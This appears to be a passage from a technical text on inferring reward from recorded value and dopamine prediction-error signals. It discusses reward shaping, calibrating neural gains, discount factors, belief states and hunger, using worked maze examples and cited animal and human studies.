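Shaping doesn't change the optimal policies, so the reason for removing it isn't obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds under any dynamics, as long as the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Skalse and Abate prove the stronger result that two rewards that differ only by shaping rank all possible futures from the same starting state in the same way, including gambles over those futures. An engineer who knows the shaped reward for every combination of state, action and next state can therefore use it in a new environment without harm.

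A problem arises when the engineer stores only one number for each state and action. For the shaped maze, these numbers are 2 for turning left, 2.5 for turning right and 5 for walking down the corridor. Suppose someone rebuilds the maze so that the right exit leads straight out, with no corridor and no food. Under the original reward, turning left earns 4 and turning right earns 0, so an agent should turn left. An agent trained on the stored numbers will turn right because 2.5 is greater than 2, and it will get no food.

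The 2.5 was a bonus for reaching the corridor, and the right exit no longer leads there. If the engineer had recalculated the shaping term for the new transition, turning right would have earned 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. Turning left would then have been better by 4, as it is under the original reward.

Fu and colleagues found the same kind of failure in experiments. They generated small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, learned rewards from an expert in each, and then changed the dynamics. A reward that depended only on the state worked as well as the true one, while a reward that could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random. In another test, they learned rewards from demonstrations of going round the left side of a wall, then moved the wall so that the only way past was on the right. Agents trained on rewards that depended on the action kept taking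 the old path, which was now blocked.

Their hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot whose two front legs they shrank and disabled after learning the reward. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl forward on its hind legs, and scored 130. A policy copied directly from the expert scored −59, and training on the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward captured much of the task but not all of it.

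Even with the potential removed, a recovered reward can be wrong under new dynamics. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet worth 10 half the time, and an observer stores the average reward of 5. If someone repairs the lever so that it always works, the stored reward should be 10. Skalse and Abate show that behaviour can't guarantee a reward that will work under any different dynamics, because it reveals only such averages. Recorded values don't help, because they depend on the same averages, but prediction errors let the observer recover the reward for each outcome separately. This is a second reason to record errors, which also work while the agent is still learning.

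An observer who knows the reward for every transition can still predict the wrong choice when the discount factor changes. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the original reward makes turning left worth 4 and turning right worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the more impatient rat should take the crumb. The shaped reward makes turning left worth 2 and turning right worth 2.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 4, so it wrongly favours turning right. The shaping term no longer cancels because it was built with the old γ. Changing γ to γ′ adds an unwanted (γ − γ′)Φ(next) to the reward for each transition.

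Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred from behaviour can be as wrong as possible after even a tiny change in γ. This worst case requires a very large potential. If γ drops from 0.9 to 0.89, a potential of 1,000 leaves a bonus of 10, as much as the pellet is worth. A potential of 5 leaves only 0.05. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone how large the potential is.

Shaping also makes it harder to guess the reward for unobserved transitions. In the rebuilt maze, an observer who knows the original reward would probably guess, correctly, that an exit without food is worth 0. Under the shaped reward that exit is worth −2, which only someone who already knew the potential would guess.

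Finally, an observer may want to know what the agent finds rewarding for its own sake. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to what people will do after a policy changes, because people adapt to the new rules. To predict how they will adapt, the observer needs to know the rewards they actually face.

For example, an experimenter might remove the pellet for our two rats. The first rat gets no reward for entering the corridor, so it will learn to turn left for the crumb. The second gets a reward of 2.5 for entering the corridor and only 2 for the crumb. If its reward of 5 at the far end came entirely from the pellet, it will keep turning right into an empty corridor. Before the change, the experimenter could have told the two rats apart only by recording their values.

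## Converting neural units to a common scale

Recovering reward means adding a drop in value to a prediction error, so the two must be in the same units. But electrodes give spikes per second and calcium indicators give brightness, and nobody knows in advance how much reward a unit of either represents. The zero point is also unknown. Dopamine neurons fire at a resting rate even when nothing surprising happens, so a prediction error of 0 might give a reading of 5 spikes per second.

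The simplest case is one in which each recording follows a straight line:

v = aV + b

d = cδ + e

Here v is the value signal, the recording that carries value, and d is the error signal, the recording that carries the prediction error. The gains a and c are positive, and b and e are the readings when the value and the error are 0. The observer knows none of these four numbers. To combine the signals, the observer multiplies the value signal by a conversion factor, the relative gain k. Putting both lines and the definition of δ into the subtraction gives

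d + k[v(current) − γv(next)] = c·r + (ka − c)[V(current) − γV(next)] + e + kb(1 − γ)

If k equals c/a, the middle term disappears and the result is c·r plus a constant. The observer never learns c, so the recovered reward is in units of the error signal. Once the constant is removed, the observer can still tell that one reward is twice another.

Any other k leaves the middle term, which is a shaping term whose potential is proportional to value. Choosing k = 0 treats the prediction error itself as the reward. The table shows the results in the maze after the rat has learned the correct values, with a = 3, b = 4, c = 1.5 and e = 5, so the right k is 0.5. The constant, which is 5.2 when k is 0.5, has already been subtracted.

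| Relative gain used | Crumb | Entering the corridor | Pellet | Total for turning left | Total for turning right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 6 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 0 | −7.5 | 0 | 0 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 0 | 30 | 19.5 | 27 |

Turning right is better by 7.5 in every row, as the shaping result guarantees, but the rewards are badly wrong in the last two rows. With k = 0, the pellet appears worthless and the crumb looks like a punishment. With k = 1, the crumb appears to be worth 65 percent of the pellet instead of 40 percent.

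Even the optimal policy can be recovered reliably only if all the readings come from the same stage of learning. Suppose an observer with k = 0 uses a new rat's errors for the crumb and the corridor, and a trained rat's error for the pellet. In units of reward, these errors are 4, 0 and 0, so turning left now looks best.

### When the constant matters

Adding a constant to every reward changes every policy's total equally if the task never ends or always takes the same number of steps. If the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, the constant can change which policy is best. In the maze, turning right takes two steps and turning left takes one, so a positive constant favours turning right and a negative one favours turning left. A constant of −10 would make the totals −4 for turning left and −5.5 for turning right, reversing the rat's choice.

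Suppose the rat can also wait in the start box, which earns no reward. If the observer forgets to subtract the 5.2, turning right is worth about 23.4 but waiting forever is worth 5.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 52, so an agent trained on this reward would never leave the box.

To find the constant, the observer can apply the formula to a transition known to have no reward. At the end of the trial, the observer needs to enter the value signal, which is 4 even if the value itself is 0. Entering 0 would add 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8 to the estimate of the last reward in every trial.

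### Three ways to find the relative gain

Unrewarded transitions can supply k as well as the constant. When r is 0, the formula rearranges to

d = −k·v(current) + kγ·v(next) + e + kb(1 − γ)

Regressing the error signal on the two value readings therefore gives the observer everything they need. In our example, the regression would return d = 5.2 − 0.5v(current) + 0.45v(next). The first coefficient gives k, the ratio 0.45 ÷ 0.5 gives a discount factor of 0.9, and the intercept is the constant to subtract.

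This works only if the prediction errors vary. In a fully trained animal on a predictable route, every error is 0 and each value fixes the next, so the recordings still determine γ but fit any k equally well. The observer needs surprises without rewards, such as cues of different value that appear at random. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) showed one monkey five pictures that predicted between 0 and 0.25 millilitres of juice on average. The dopamine response to a picture rose with the amount it predicted. The regression would also need value recordings from the same trials.

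Noise in the value readings tends to pull the coefficients towards zero. If both shrink in proportion, k is too small and the recovered reward is off only by a shaping term, but if they shrink unequally, the estimate of γ is also wrong, which is worse. The regression also assumes that the observer knows which transitions are unrewarded. That may be reasonable when the reward is juice in a laboratory, but when a songbird listens to itself practise, the observer is still trying to find out which transitions are rewarded.

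Another calibration uses a reward of unknown size, as long as the animal receives the same one twice, once as a surprise and once after a cue that predicts it. Suppose the surprising juice gives an error signal of 20 and a value signal of 4 just before it arrives. The predicted juice gives an error signal of 5 and a value signal of 34. If the animal is in the same situation after both, the next value is the same and drops out of the comparison:

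20 + 4k = 5 + 34k

so k = 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. Both sides then come to 22. Subtracting 1.8 for the discounted next value, if the value signal returns to 4, and then the constant of 5.2 leaves 15, the reward in units of the error signal.

The observer can find k without knowing γ, even if the animal's predictions are inaccurate. The method assumes that the juice is equally rewarding in both cases, so the animal can't be thirstier in one than in the other. It also assumes that neither gain changes with the prediction. An intermediate case would test the assumed straight-line relationships. If a cue raises the value signal only to 19, halfway between 4 and 34, the error signal for the same juice should be 22 − 0.5 × 19 = 12.5.

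The observer can also change the value signal by stimulating the neurons that carry it, as Campbell and colleagues did in the striatum. In our example, a pulse that raises the value signal by 10 should raise the error signal by 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 when it begins and lower it by 5 when it ends. These two responses give k and γ. Because the observer causes the change, this is better evidence than a correlation that the error depends on the recorded value. The method assumes that the stimulation reaches the dopamine neurons only through the value signal and isn't rewarding in itself. Stimulation can also make neurons fire in patterns that never occur naturally, and the gain may be different for those patterns.

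### A wrong discount factor

If the observer has the right k but uses a discount factor γ̂ instead of the learner's own γ, the recovered reward in the learner's units contains an extra

(γ − γ̂)V(next)

and the constant changes slightly. The extra term isn't a shaping term, because the agent keeps it after leaving the state and so can collect it repeatedly by going in circles.

Suppose the rat can pace up and down the corridor, where the value is 10, before eating the pellet. Pacing earns nothing and only delays the pellet. An observer who uses a γ̂ of 0.7 when γ is 0.9 will recover a reward of (0.9 − 0.7) × 10 = 2 for every step of pacing. At the true discount factor, pacing forever is then worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20, while eating the pellet is worth 10, so an agent trained on the recovered reward would pace forever and never eat.

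A discount factor that is too high causes the opposite problem. An observer who ignores discounting sets γ̂ to 1, and so infers a penalty of a tenth of the next state's value on every step. In the original maze, this lowers the total for turning right from 9 to 8, which is still better than the crumb. If the corridor took five unrewarded steps to reach and cross, the true total would be about 5.9, but the recovered rewards would add up to only 2.6, so the agent would choose the crumb.

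These mistakes are hard to notice. An observer who recovers the reward with γ̂ and then plans with γ̂ will reproduce the recorded prediction errors and values, because the extra term exactly offsets the change in discounting. If the learner's values are optimal, its behaviour will look optimal under the wrong reward too. The error shows up only when someone uses the reward with the true discount factor or in a changed environment.

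A single γ may not exist. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013), a review of dopamine research, describes monkeys for which a reward lost 25 percent of its value when the delay rose from 2 seconds to 4, 50 percent at 8 seconds and 75 percent at 16. Those figures imply a discount factor of about 0.87 per second between 2 and 4 seconds and about 0.92 between 8 and 16, so any fixed γ̂ would be wrong for some delays.

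### What remains without straight lines

All three calibrations assume that the signals are linear. Caplin and Dean, in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, worked out what an observer can test with much weaker assumptions. They considered an agent that holds a lottery, with a known chance of winning each of several prizes, and then learns which prize it won. The observer records the dopamine response at that moment and makes no assumption about how rewarding each prize is or what the agent expects from each lottery.

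A prediction error should obey three axioms. If one prize produces a larger response than another when both come from the same lottery, it should do so for every lottery that offers both. If a prize produces a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, the same should be true of any other prize that both lotteries offer. And all prizes that were certain in advance should produce the same response, however good or bad they are.

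With only two prizes, a signal satisfies these axioms if and only if we can assign a reward to each prize and a prediction to each lottery so that the response rises with the reward, falls with the prediction, and is the same whenever the two are equal. With more prizes, the proof requires further technical conditions.

This approach can rule out whole classes of explanation. In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, Caplin and Dean point out that a signal for how surprising an event is would break the first two axioms, because an unlikely loss would produce a larger response than a likely win. A signal for reward alone would break the third. The usual method, correlating brain activity with the errors from a particular learning model, distinguishes these explanations less well. When Caplin and Dean simulated one published experiment, the reward and two different versions of the prediction error varied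 almost identically from trial to trial.

*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes a test in which 14 volunteers played lotteries in a brain scanner. The researchers excluded data from two volunteers who moved too much. Each lottery could win or lose $5, with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent chance of winning. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum that receives many dopamine fibres, satisfied all three axioms. *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) reports the same result for the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex. Activity in the anterior insula did not satisfy all three, so no reward prediction error model of this kind can explain it.

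Scanners measure blood oxygen, not dopamine, and a brain region can pass the test even if it doesn't contain one unified error signal. Caplin notes that the nucleus accumbens response might combine two signals that differ in timing and size. Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues recorded electrical activity inside the nucleus accumbens of epilepsy patients and did not find a unified prediction error (*No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, 2015). If two signals with different gains contribute to the scanner's reading, no single k will convert it.

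The third axiom is also easier to satisfy with poor data than the first two, because it predicts no difference between two responses and noise can hide a real one. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (Liu, Linnell and Bach, 2026) applied the first two to skin conductance, pupil size, heartbeat and breathing in people who received uncomfortable electric shocks. All four measures responded to the shocks, but none rose or fell steadily with how unexpected the shock was. An observer therefore couldn't substitute these cheaper measurements for an error signal, at least not for shocks.

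### Why the axioms don't supply units

A signal that passes the test reveals only how the rewards rank. Caplin and Dean show that if one assignment of rewards fits the data, so does any other with the same order. Ranking isn't enough for the subtraction, or even for predicting choices that involve delay. In the maze, if the pellet's reward is 10, the crumb ranks below it whether the crumb's reward is 4 or 9.5. But the delayed pellet is worth only 9, so the rat should turn right for the pellet if the crumb's reward is 4, and left for the crumb if it is 9.5.

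To compare differences in reward, Caplin and Dean need a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the response depends only on the reward minus the prediction, though it could still be a curved function of that difference. As Zhu (2026) explains in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, researchers can use a straight-line relation, which recovers the hidden quantity up to its scale and zero point, or a relation that merely rises, which recovers only its order. The units in the calibrations above come from the straight lines, not from the axioms.

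"Reward" also has a broader meaning in this work than in the subtraction. Volunteers who see in the scanner that they have won $5 don't receive the money until later. In temporal-difference terms, their response reflects r + γV(next), and most or all of that sum may be the value of the money to come. The axioms can be tested without recording values, but such tests can't separate r from γV(next).

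### Where dopamine responses bend

Direct recordings from dopamine neurons show the range over which firing is linear in prediction error. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, Bayer and Glimcher (2005) recorded from monkeys that earned different amounts of water depending on when they moved their eyes. They used regression to predict the firing of each of 50 neurons from the current reward and the ten before it. The firing matched the current reward minus a weighted average of past rewards, with recent ones counting most. When the outcome was better than this average, firing increased roughly linearly with the difference, in one example neuron up to three or four times the resting rate.

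The neurons fired only about 5 times a second at rest, and for much worse outcomes they stopped firing. This floor can make the absence of a reward look like a reward. Suppose the experimenter withholds the predicted juice in our example. The error signal should fall from 5 to −10, but it stops at 0. The value signal drops from 34 to 4, so the formula gives 0 + 0.5 × (34 − 0.9 × 4) = 15.2, or 10 after subtracting the constant. The observer would conclude that getting nothing is two-thirds as rewarding as getting the juice.

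Schultz replies that the length of the pause in firing still reflects the size of a negative error, so the observer could measure the pause instead of counting spikes in a fixed window. The observer could also measure dopamine release directly. Hart, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic Dopamine Release in the Rat Nucleus Accumbens*, found that this release encodes positive and negative errors symmetrically. Each measurement has its own units, so the observer would have to recalibrate k.

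Rescaling is harder to correct. Tobler and colleagues also used cues that predicted two volumes of juice with equal probability: 0 or 0.05 millilitres, 0 or 0.15, and 0 or 0.5. The larger volume always exceeds the expected volume, by ten times as much for the last cue as for the first. Yet the neurons responded almost identically in all three cases, even though most of them distinguished between 0.05 and 0.5 millilitres when the juice came without a cue. Their gain had adjusted to the range of likely outcomes, which Schultz reports takes less than 2 seconds.

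So c changes from cue to cue. Suppose juice raises the error signal by 10 after both the first cue and the last. The value signal, whose gain stays fixed, is 1 above its baseline after the first cue and 10 above after the last. An observer who calibrates on the last cue will find that k is 1 and recover a reward of 10 + 10 = 20 for the large drink. For the small drink, which has a tenth of the volume, the observer will recover 10 + 1 = 11, so it will appear to be worth more than half as much as the large one.

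Averaging over the two outcomes of each cue gives 1 and 10, which is the correct ratio. But the average is right only because accurate predictions make the errors cancel, so the dopamine recording adds nothing to it. Finding a separate k for each cue isn't straightforward either, because comparing predicted with surprising juice requires changing the prediction without changing the gain, and a new prediction often comes with a new range. Tobler and colleagues found limited evidence that the gain depends on the gap between the possible volumes, not on their average. If so, the observer could compare cues with different averages but the same gap. The observer may need to take the same precaution with the value signal, because neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex also adapt to the range of values on offer.

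Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used cues of this kind for another purpose. They first measured how much utility, or subjective value, two monkeys got from different amounts of juice by having them choose between safe drinks and gambles. On one day, one monkey was indifferent between a certain 0.76 millilitres and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 millilitres. So for this monkey, going from 0.1 to 0.76 added as much utility as going from 0.76 to 1.2, although the first increase was 50% larger. Across the whole range, an extra drop added the most utility in the middle and less at either end.

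The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles of 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres, 0.5 or 0.8, and 0.9 or 1.2. In each gamble, the outcomes differed by 0.3 millilitres and the better one exceeded the average by 0.15, so adaptation to the range shouldn't by itself make the responses differ. The response to the better outcome was about twice as strong for the middle gamble as for the other two, in line with the monkeys' utility. For the worse outcomes, the population's responses weren't significantly related to utility, perhaps because firing rates can't fall below zero.

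Utility coding is a problem only for an observer who measures reward in millilitres. The reward in the subtraction is in the learner's own units, and a thirsty monkey may not value every drop equally. Comparing responses to predicted and surprising juice still works, because the drink is the same both times. But an observer with only dopamine recordings couldn't tell whether a curved response comes from the monkey's utility or from the neurons' own limits. Stauffer and colleagues could tell because they had measured utility separately, from the monkey's choices.

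Choices can also help check the value signal. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* explains that when a monkey is indifferent between a safe reward and a gamble, the two have equal subjective value, even if they yield different amounts of juice on average. A recording that carries the monkey's subjective value should therefore give the same reading for both, whatever its gain and zero point, and even if its relation to value is curved.

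## When the recorded value is not the one the error uses

A signal can give equal readings for equally attractive options and still not be the value that goes into the prediction error. Many things increase as an animal approaches a reward, such as its arousal and often its running speed. Suppose the observer has already converted the recording into the units of the error signal, but it carries some other function of state, U, instead of the learner's value, V. The subtraction then gives

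δ + U(current) − γU(next) = r + γ[V(next) − U(next)] − [V(current) − U(current)]

= r + γΦ(next) − Φ(current), where Φ = V − U

If the recorded value differs from the one used in the prediction error, the recovered reward can again differ from the true reward by a shaping term, which recording the value was supposed to rule out. The potential in that term is now the gap between the real value and the recorded signal.

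The trained rat in the maze values the start box at 9 and the corridor at 10. If the recording follows the rat's running speed instead, and reads 3 in the start box, 1 in the corridor and 0 at the end, the observer will recover rewards of 2.1 for entering the corridor, 1 for the pellet and −2 for the crumb. The real rewards are 0, 10 and 4.

Recording only part of the value causes the same problem. Suppose a rat works for food and water, and its error signal covers both, but the observer records neurons that carry only the value of future food. The missing value of water becomes the potential. The recovered reward is correct for food, but for water it is the prediction error, so a fully predicted drink appears to give no reward.

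### Which mistakes behaviour can reveal

An observer can't detect a misread value, however large the mistake, by training an artificial agent on the recovered reward and checking whether it behaves like the animal. If the observer reads the corridor's value as 1,010 instead of 10, the recovered reward is −900 for entering the corridor and 1,010 for the pellet. The total for turning right is −900 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 9, and the crumb is still worth 4. The agent will turn right, and it will make occasional mistakes as often as the rat does.

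Any distortion of the error signal, by contrast, changes the recovered reward by the same amount. Suppose the value recording is perfect, but the neurons that carry the error also respond to the crumb's strong smell, which adds 6 to the signal. The crumb then appears to be worth 10, more than the 9 for turning right, and the agent goes left. Even an extra 1 would narrow the gap between the exits from 5 to 4, so the agent would turn right about 55 times for every left turn instead of 148.

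A misread value leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the mistake depends on the state alone. A value signal that is 6 higher whenever the rat is about to turn left would inflate the crumb's recovered reward, just as the smell did. A mistake about the value of the end of the trial is discounted more after a longer route, so a large enough mistake can also change which route looks best. Conversely, some distortions of the error signal are shaping terms. If the neurons also respond to changes in some other quantity, discounted in the same way, the optimal policy stays the same and the mistake is just as hard to notice.

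An observer can catch some misread values by checking whether the recovered reward drifts during learning. In our example, the running-speed signal is 1 in the corridor both before and after training, so the recovered reward for the pellet falls from 11 on the first run to 1 after training. But a signal equal to the value plus a fixed function of state would pass this check, because the gap between the signal and the value never changes and the observer would recover the same wrong reward on every run.

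### Calling a signal "value"

The choice of V, which we have so far treated as known, is itself open to dispute. Take any potential Φ, and let r′ be the shaped reward and V′ = V − Φ the value that goes with it. We can then describe the same neurons as carrying V in an animal whose reward is r, or as carrying V′ + Φ in an animal whose reward is r′. Both descriptions predict the same errors, learning and behaviour. If a neuron's signal is 10 in the corridor, it may carry the first rat's value of 10, or the second rat's value of 5 plus another 5 that isn't value. Calling the whole signal "value" assumes that the reward is r. The subtraction makes this assumption, so it gives 10 for the pellet either way, which is wrong if the second description is true.

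Hunger is a more natural example. An animal might eat because relief from hunger is rewarding, or because hunger is a continuing punishment that eating stops. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, take the first view. They define drive, D, as a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state, and reward as the fall in drive, D(current) − D(next). They prove that an animal that maximises its total discounted reward also minimises its total discounted drive.

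Suppose we punish the animal by (1 − γ)D(next) on each step instead of rewarding relief. The two rewards differ by D(current) − γD(next), which is a shaping term with potential −D. So the value under the relief account equals the value under the punishment account plus the drive. The table shows an example with γ = 0.9, in which a hungry animal's drive falls from 10 to 0 when it eats.

| Situation of the hungry animal | Signal | If relief is rewarding | If hunger is punishing |
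|---|---|---|---|
| Food is one step away | 10 | Value of 10 | Value of 0, plus drive of 10 |
| Food is two steps away | 9 | Value of 9 | Value of −1, plus drive of 10 |
| Food will never come | 0 | Value of 0 | Value of −10, plus drive of 10 |

If γ were 1, the punishment would disappear and the relief reward would be only a shaping term. Every path between the same two bodily states would then give the same total reward, even one that nearly starved the animal. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount the future for reward-seeking to keep them healthy.

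The best reply to the labelling objection is that the two descriptions imply different wiring. To compute the prediction error, the circuit has to take the difference between successive values but only has to add the reward. An experimenter could test which description fits an input by switching it on and holding it steady. If the input acts as value, the error signal should jump when it starts, dip when it stops, and stay slightly below baseline in between because of discounting. If it acts as reward, the error signal should stay up for as long as the input lasts. Campbell and colleagues found the first pattern when they stimulated neurons in the striatum.

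So value is the input that gets differenced, and reward is the input that doesn't. This rule could settle whether hunger is punishing or relief from it is rewarding. If relief is rewarding, the undifferenced input should be quiet while the animal is hungry and burst when it eats. If hunger is punishing, that input should stay negative until the animal eats.

The reply assumes, first, that the observer has found every input that is differenced to compute the prediction error. If a second brain region supplies such an input and nobody records it, its contribution becomes the potential in the recovered reward. Showing that the recorded neurons act as value doesn't rule this out.

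It also assumes that being differenced is what makes a signal value. Suppose an animal is born with a liking for tunnels, in the form of a fixed input Φ that the circuit differences together with a learned input L. The prediction error is

δ = r + γ[L(next) + Φ(next)] − [L(current) + Φ(current)]

= [r + γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + γL(next) − L(current)

In the first line, value is everything that gets differenced, and the reward is r. In the second, value is only what the animal learns, and the inborn liking is a shaping bonus. Further stimulation cannot distinguish them because both lines describe the same circuit.

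The case for the first reading is that learning eventually cancels the inborn input. L settles at V − Φ, so the liking, like a high initial value, has no effect on what a fully trained animal prefers. The case for the second is that the liking is inborn, so someone who wants to copy the brain's built-in guidance would want to know about it.

The rule's classification also depends on where the brain calculates the fall in hunger. If a region outside the dopamine circuit calculates it and sends only the result to the dopamine neurons, the rule classifies that result as reward. If the dopamine circuit receives the level of hunger and calculates the fall itself, the rule classifies hunger as a negative part of value. The animal might behave almost the same way in both cases.

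### What the animal believes

The formula also refers to states, and the animal may not divide the world into the same states as the experimenter. Often it can't observe everything that matters. It may then use a belief state, which gives a probability for each situation it could be in, and average the values of those situations, weighted by their probabilities.

Dopamine responses appear to follow such beliefs. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, trained 11 mice with a single odour that came before either 1 or 10 microlitres of sugar water. The amount stayed the same for a block of five trials, and a tone marked the start of each new block without revealing the amount. A mouse that is 80 percent sure it is in a 1-microlitre block should expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 microlitres.

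After thousands of trials, the researchers added a few blocks with drink sizes in between. If the mice had only one expectation for the odour, the dopamine response should always have risen in a straight line with the size of the drink. It did on the first trial of a block, but on the second it no longer rose steadily. A model with belief states reproduced this pattern, and the standard model couldn't. The mice's licking changed to match. After the second trial, they licked more in anticipation of the smaller in-between drinks and less for the larger ones.

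In the belief model, this happens because of what the mice concluded from the first drink. A mouse that gets 4 microlitres probably concludes that it is in a small block, so the next 4 are more than it expects. A mouse that gets 8 probably concludes that it is in a big block, so the next 8 are less than it expects. The table shows an idealised mouse that is certain of its conclusion, with each microlitre worth 1. One observer adds the error to the mouse's own expectation. Another labels the state by the odour and adds the error to the average value for that odour, 5.5. We can ignore discounting and what follows the drink.

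| Drink on the second trial | Mouse's expectation | Error | Reward from the mouse's expectation | Reward from the odour's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 10 | −2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5.5 |

The second observer would conclude that 4 microlitres is worth more than twice as much to mice as 8 microlitres, and that 1 and 10 microlitres are worth the same to them.

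Wrong labels can also make an observer infer a reward where there is none. Suppose a light comes on after the odour and signals to the mouse that it is in a big block. The mouse's value rises from 5.5 to 10, an error of 4.5. An observer who labels both moments "waiting after the odour" sees no change in value and attributes a reward of 4.5 to the light. The drink then appears to be worth 5.5, so the recovered total of 10 is still right. The misreading is still a shaping term, but its potential depends on what the mouse believes, so an observer whose labels leave out that belief cannot cancel it.

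The observer can avoid these mistakes by reading the value on the same trial as the error. That value already reflects what the mouse believes, so the observer doesn't have to work out the belief separately. The mistakes can arise from averaging, or from recording values in one group of animals and errors in another and matching them by the experimenter's labels.

Beliefs also matter when animals choose. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025), mice chose between two ports. One gave water 75 percent of the time and the other never did, and the ports swapped roles without warning after 7 to 23 rewards. Models in which the mice updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, matched both the choices and the dopamine release better than the alternatives.

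In this task, one port's value can change while the mouse is at the other. If a mouse is 95 percent sure that the left port is the good one and gets nothing there, its confidence should drop to about 83 percent. Its chance of finding water on the right has then risen from about 4 percent to 13 percent without a visit there. A value recorded on its last visit to the right would be out of date.

One of the successful models in this study updates only beliefs and doesn't learn from prediction errors. The researchers calculated an error for it afterwards by subtracting the expected reward from the actual reward. The choices couldn't reliably distinguish this model from one that combines beliefs with error-driven learning. This doesn't matter for recovering reward, because the subtraction requires the signal to equal the prediction error but doesn't depend on what the brain uses it for.

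*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on experiments that varied how reliably a cue predicted reward, similarly concludes that dopamine tracks prediction errors based on belief states.

### Values the animal has inferred

An animal can also infer the value of something it has never experienced with a reward. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, played rats pairs of sounds, A followed by B and C followed by D, with no reward. They then taught the rats that B predicted food and D didn't. Afterward, the rats went to the food cup more when they heard A than when they heard C. The 52 neurons that the researchers identified as probable dopamine neurons also responded more to A than to C.

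The standard temporal-difference account uses cached values, which come only from direct experience. The rats never heard A after learning that B meant food, so A's cached value should have been 0, and A should have produced no more error than C. Gershman's *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* explains such responses by adding beliefs about how cues and outcomes are related.

Suppose sound A produces a prediction error of 8 because the rat infers that food worth 8 is coming. An observer who records a brain region that holds only cached values sees a value of 0 before and after the sound, and so recovers a reward of 8 for a sound the rat has never found rewarding. An observer who records the inferred value sees it rise by 8 and recovers a reward of 0.

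A harder case arises if the brain mixes the two kinds of value. Suppose the error uses the inferred value N for the next state and the cached value C for the current one:

δ = r + γN(next) − C(current)

Suppose the error uses one value function, N, for the next state and another, C, for the current state. Recording N and applying the subtraction gives r + N(current) − C(current). Like the extra term from a wrong discount factor, N(current) − C(current) isn't a shaping term, and an agent could collect it repeatedly by moving back and forth between states where N is higher than C. So recording the wrong value function is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if the error uses the same value function for both states.

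### When hunger and thirst change the reward

Unlike beliefs, which change what an animal expects, hunger and thirst can change the reward itself. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, reward is the reduction in drive, and drive can be the square of the body's deficit. A unit of food then has a reward of 25 − 16 = 9 when the deficit is 5, but only 1 when the deficit is 1. If there is no deficit, the same food takes the body past its ideal state and has a reward of −1. Mineault and colleagues point out that food doesn't lose its appeal as completely as water does, because the body can store fat.

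Dopamine release can shift with such changes within a day. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, trained eight rats to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. Before some sessions, the rats had unlimited access to one of the rewards for an hour, and they then preferred the other. When the researchers unexpectedly swapped the rewards, dopamine rose for the reward the rats still wanted, but not for the one they had just had freely. In the next session, when the rats were hungry again, their dopamine responses were back to normal from the first trial.

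An observer can handle this by treating hunger as part of the state. The subtraction then gives the reward for a pellet at that level of hunger, as long as the error and both value readings come from the same moment. If the observer averages over hungry and full rats, the result may be wrong for both. To say what the recovered reward depends on, the observer must also record hunger or a proxy for it, such as how much the rat has eaten.

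It matters exactly when hunger changes. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and multiplies it by a weight, m, for the current need. In the version they compared with Papageorgiou and colleagues' data, the need also scales the prediction errors. Suppose the whole error uses the weight before a bite, m, but the value reading after the bite already reflects a lower weight, m′. The recovered reward then contains an extra

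γ(m − m′)V(next)

where V is the value at full hunger. If one bite lowers the weight from 1 to 0.8 and another pellet worth 10 is one step away, the first pellet appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 too much. This mistake has the same form as using the wrong discount factor, so it can change the optimal policy. There would be no mistake if the brain had used the new weight for the next state's value. The observer therefore has to know which level of hunger enters each part of the error.

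The dopamine responses to a cue and to the reward it predicts may not change together. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine in rats before and after a large meal. The meal reduced the response to a sound that predicted a food pellet, but not the response to the pellet. After a few more pairings of the sound and the pellet, the response to the sound returned to its earlier level.

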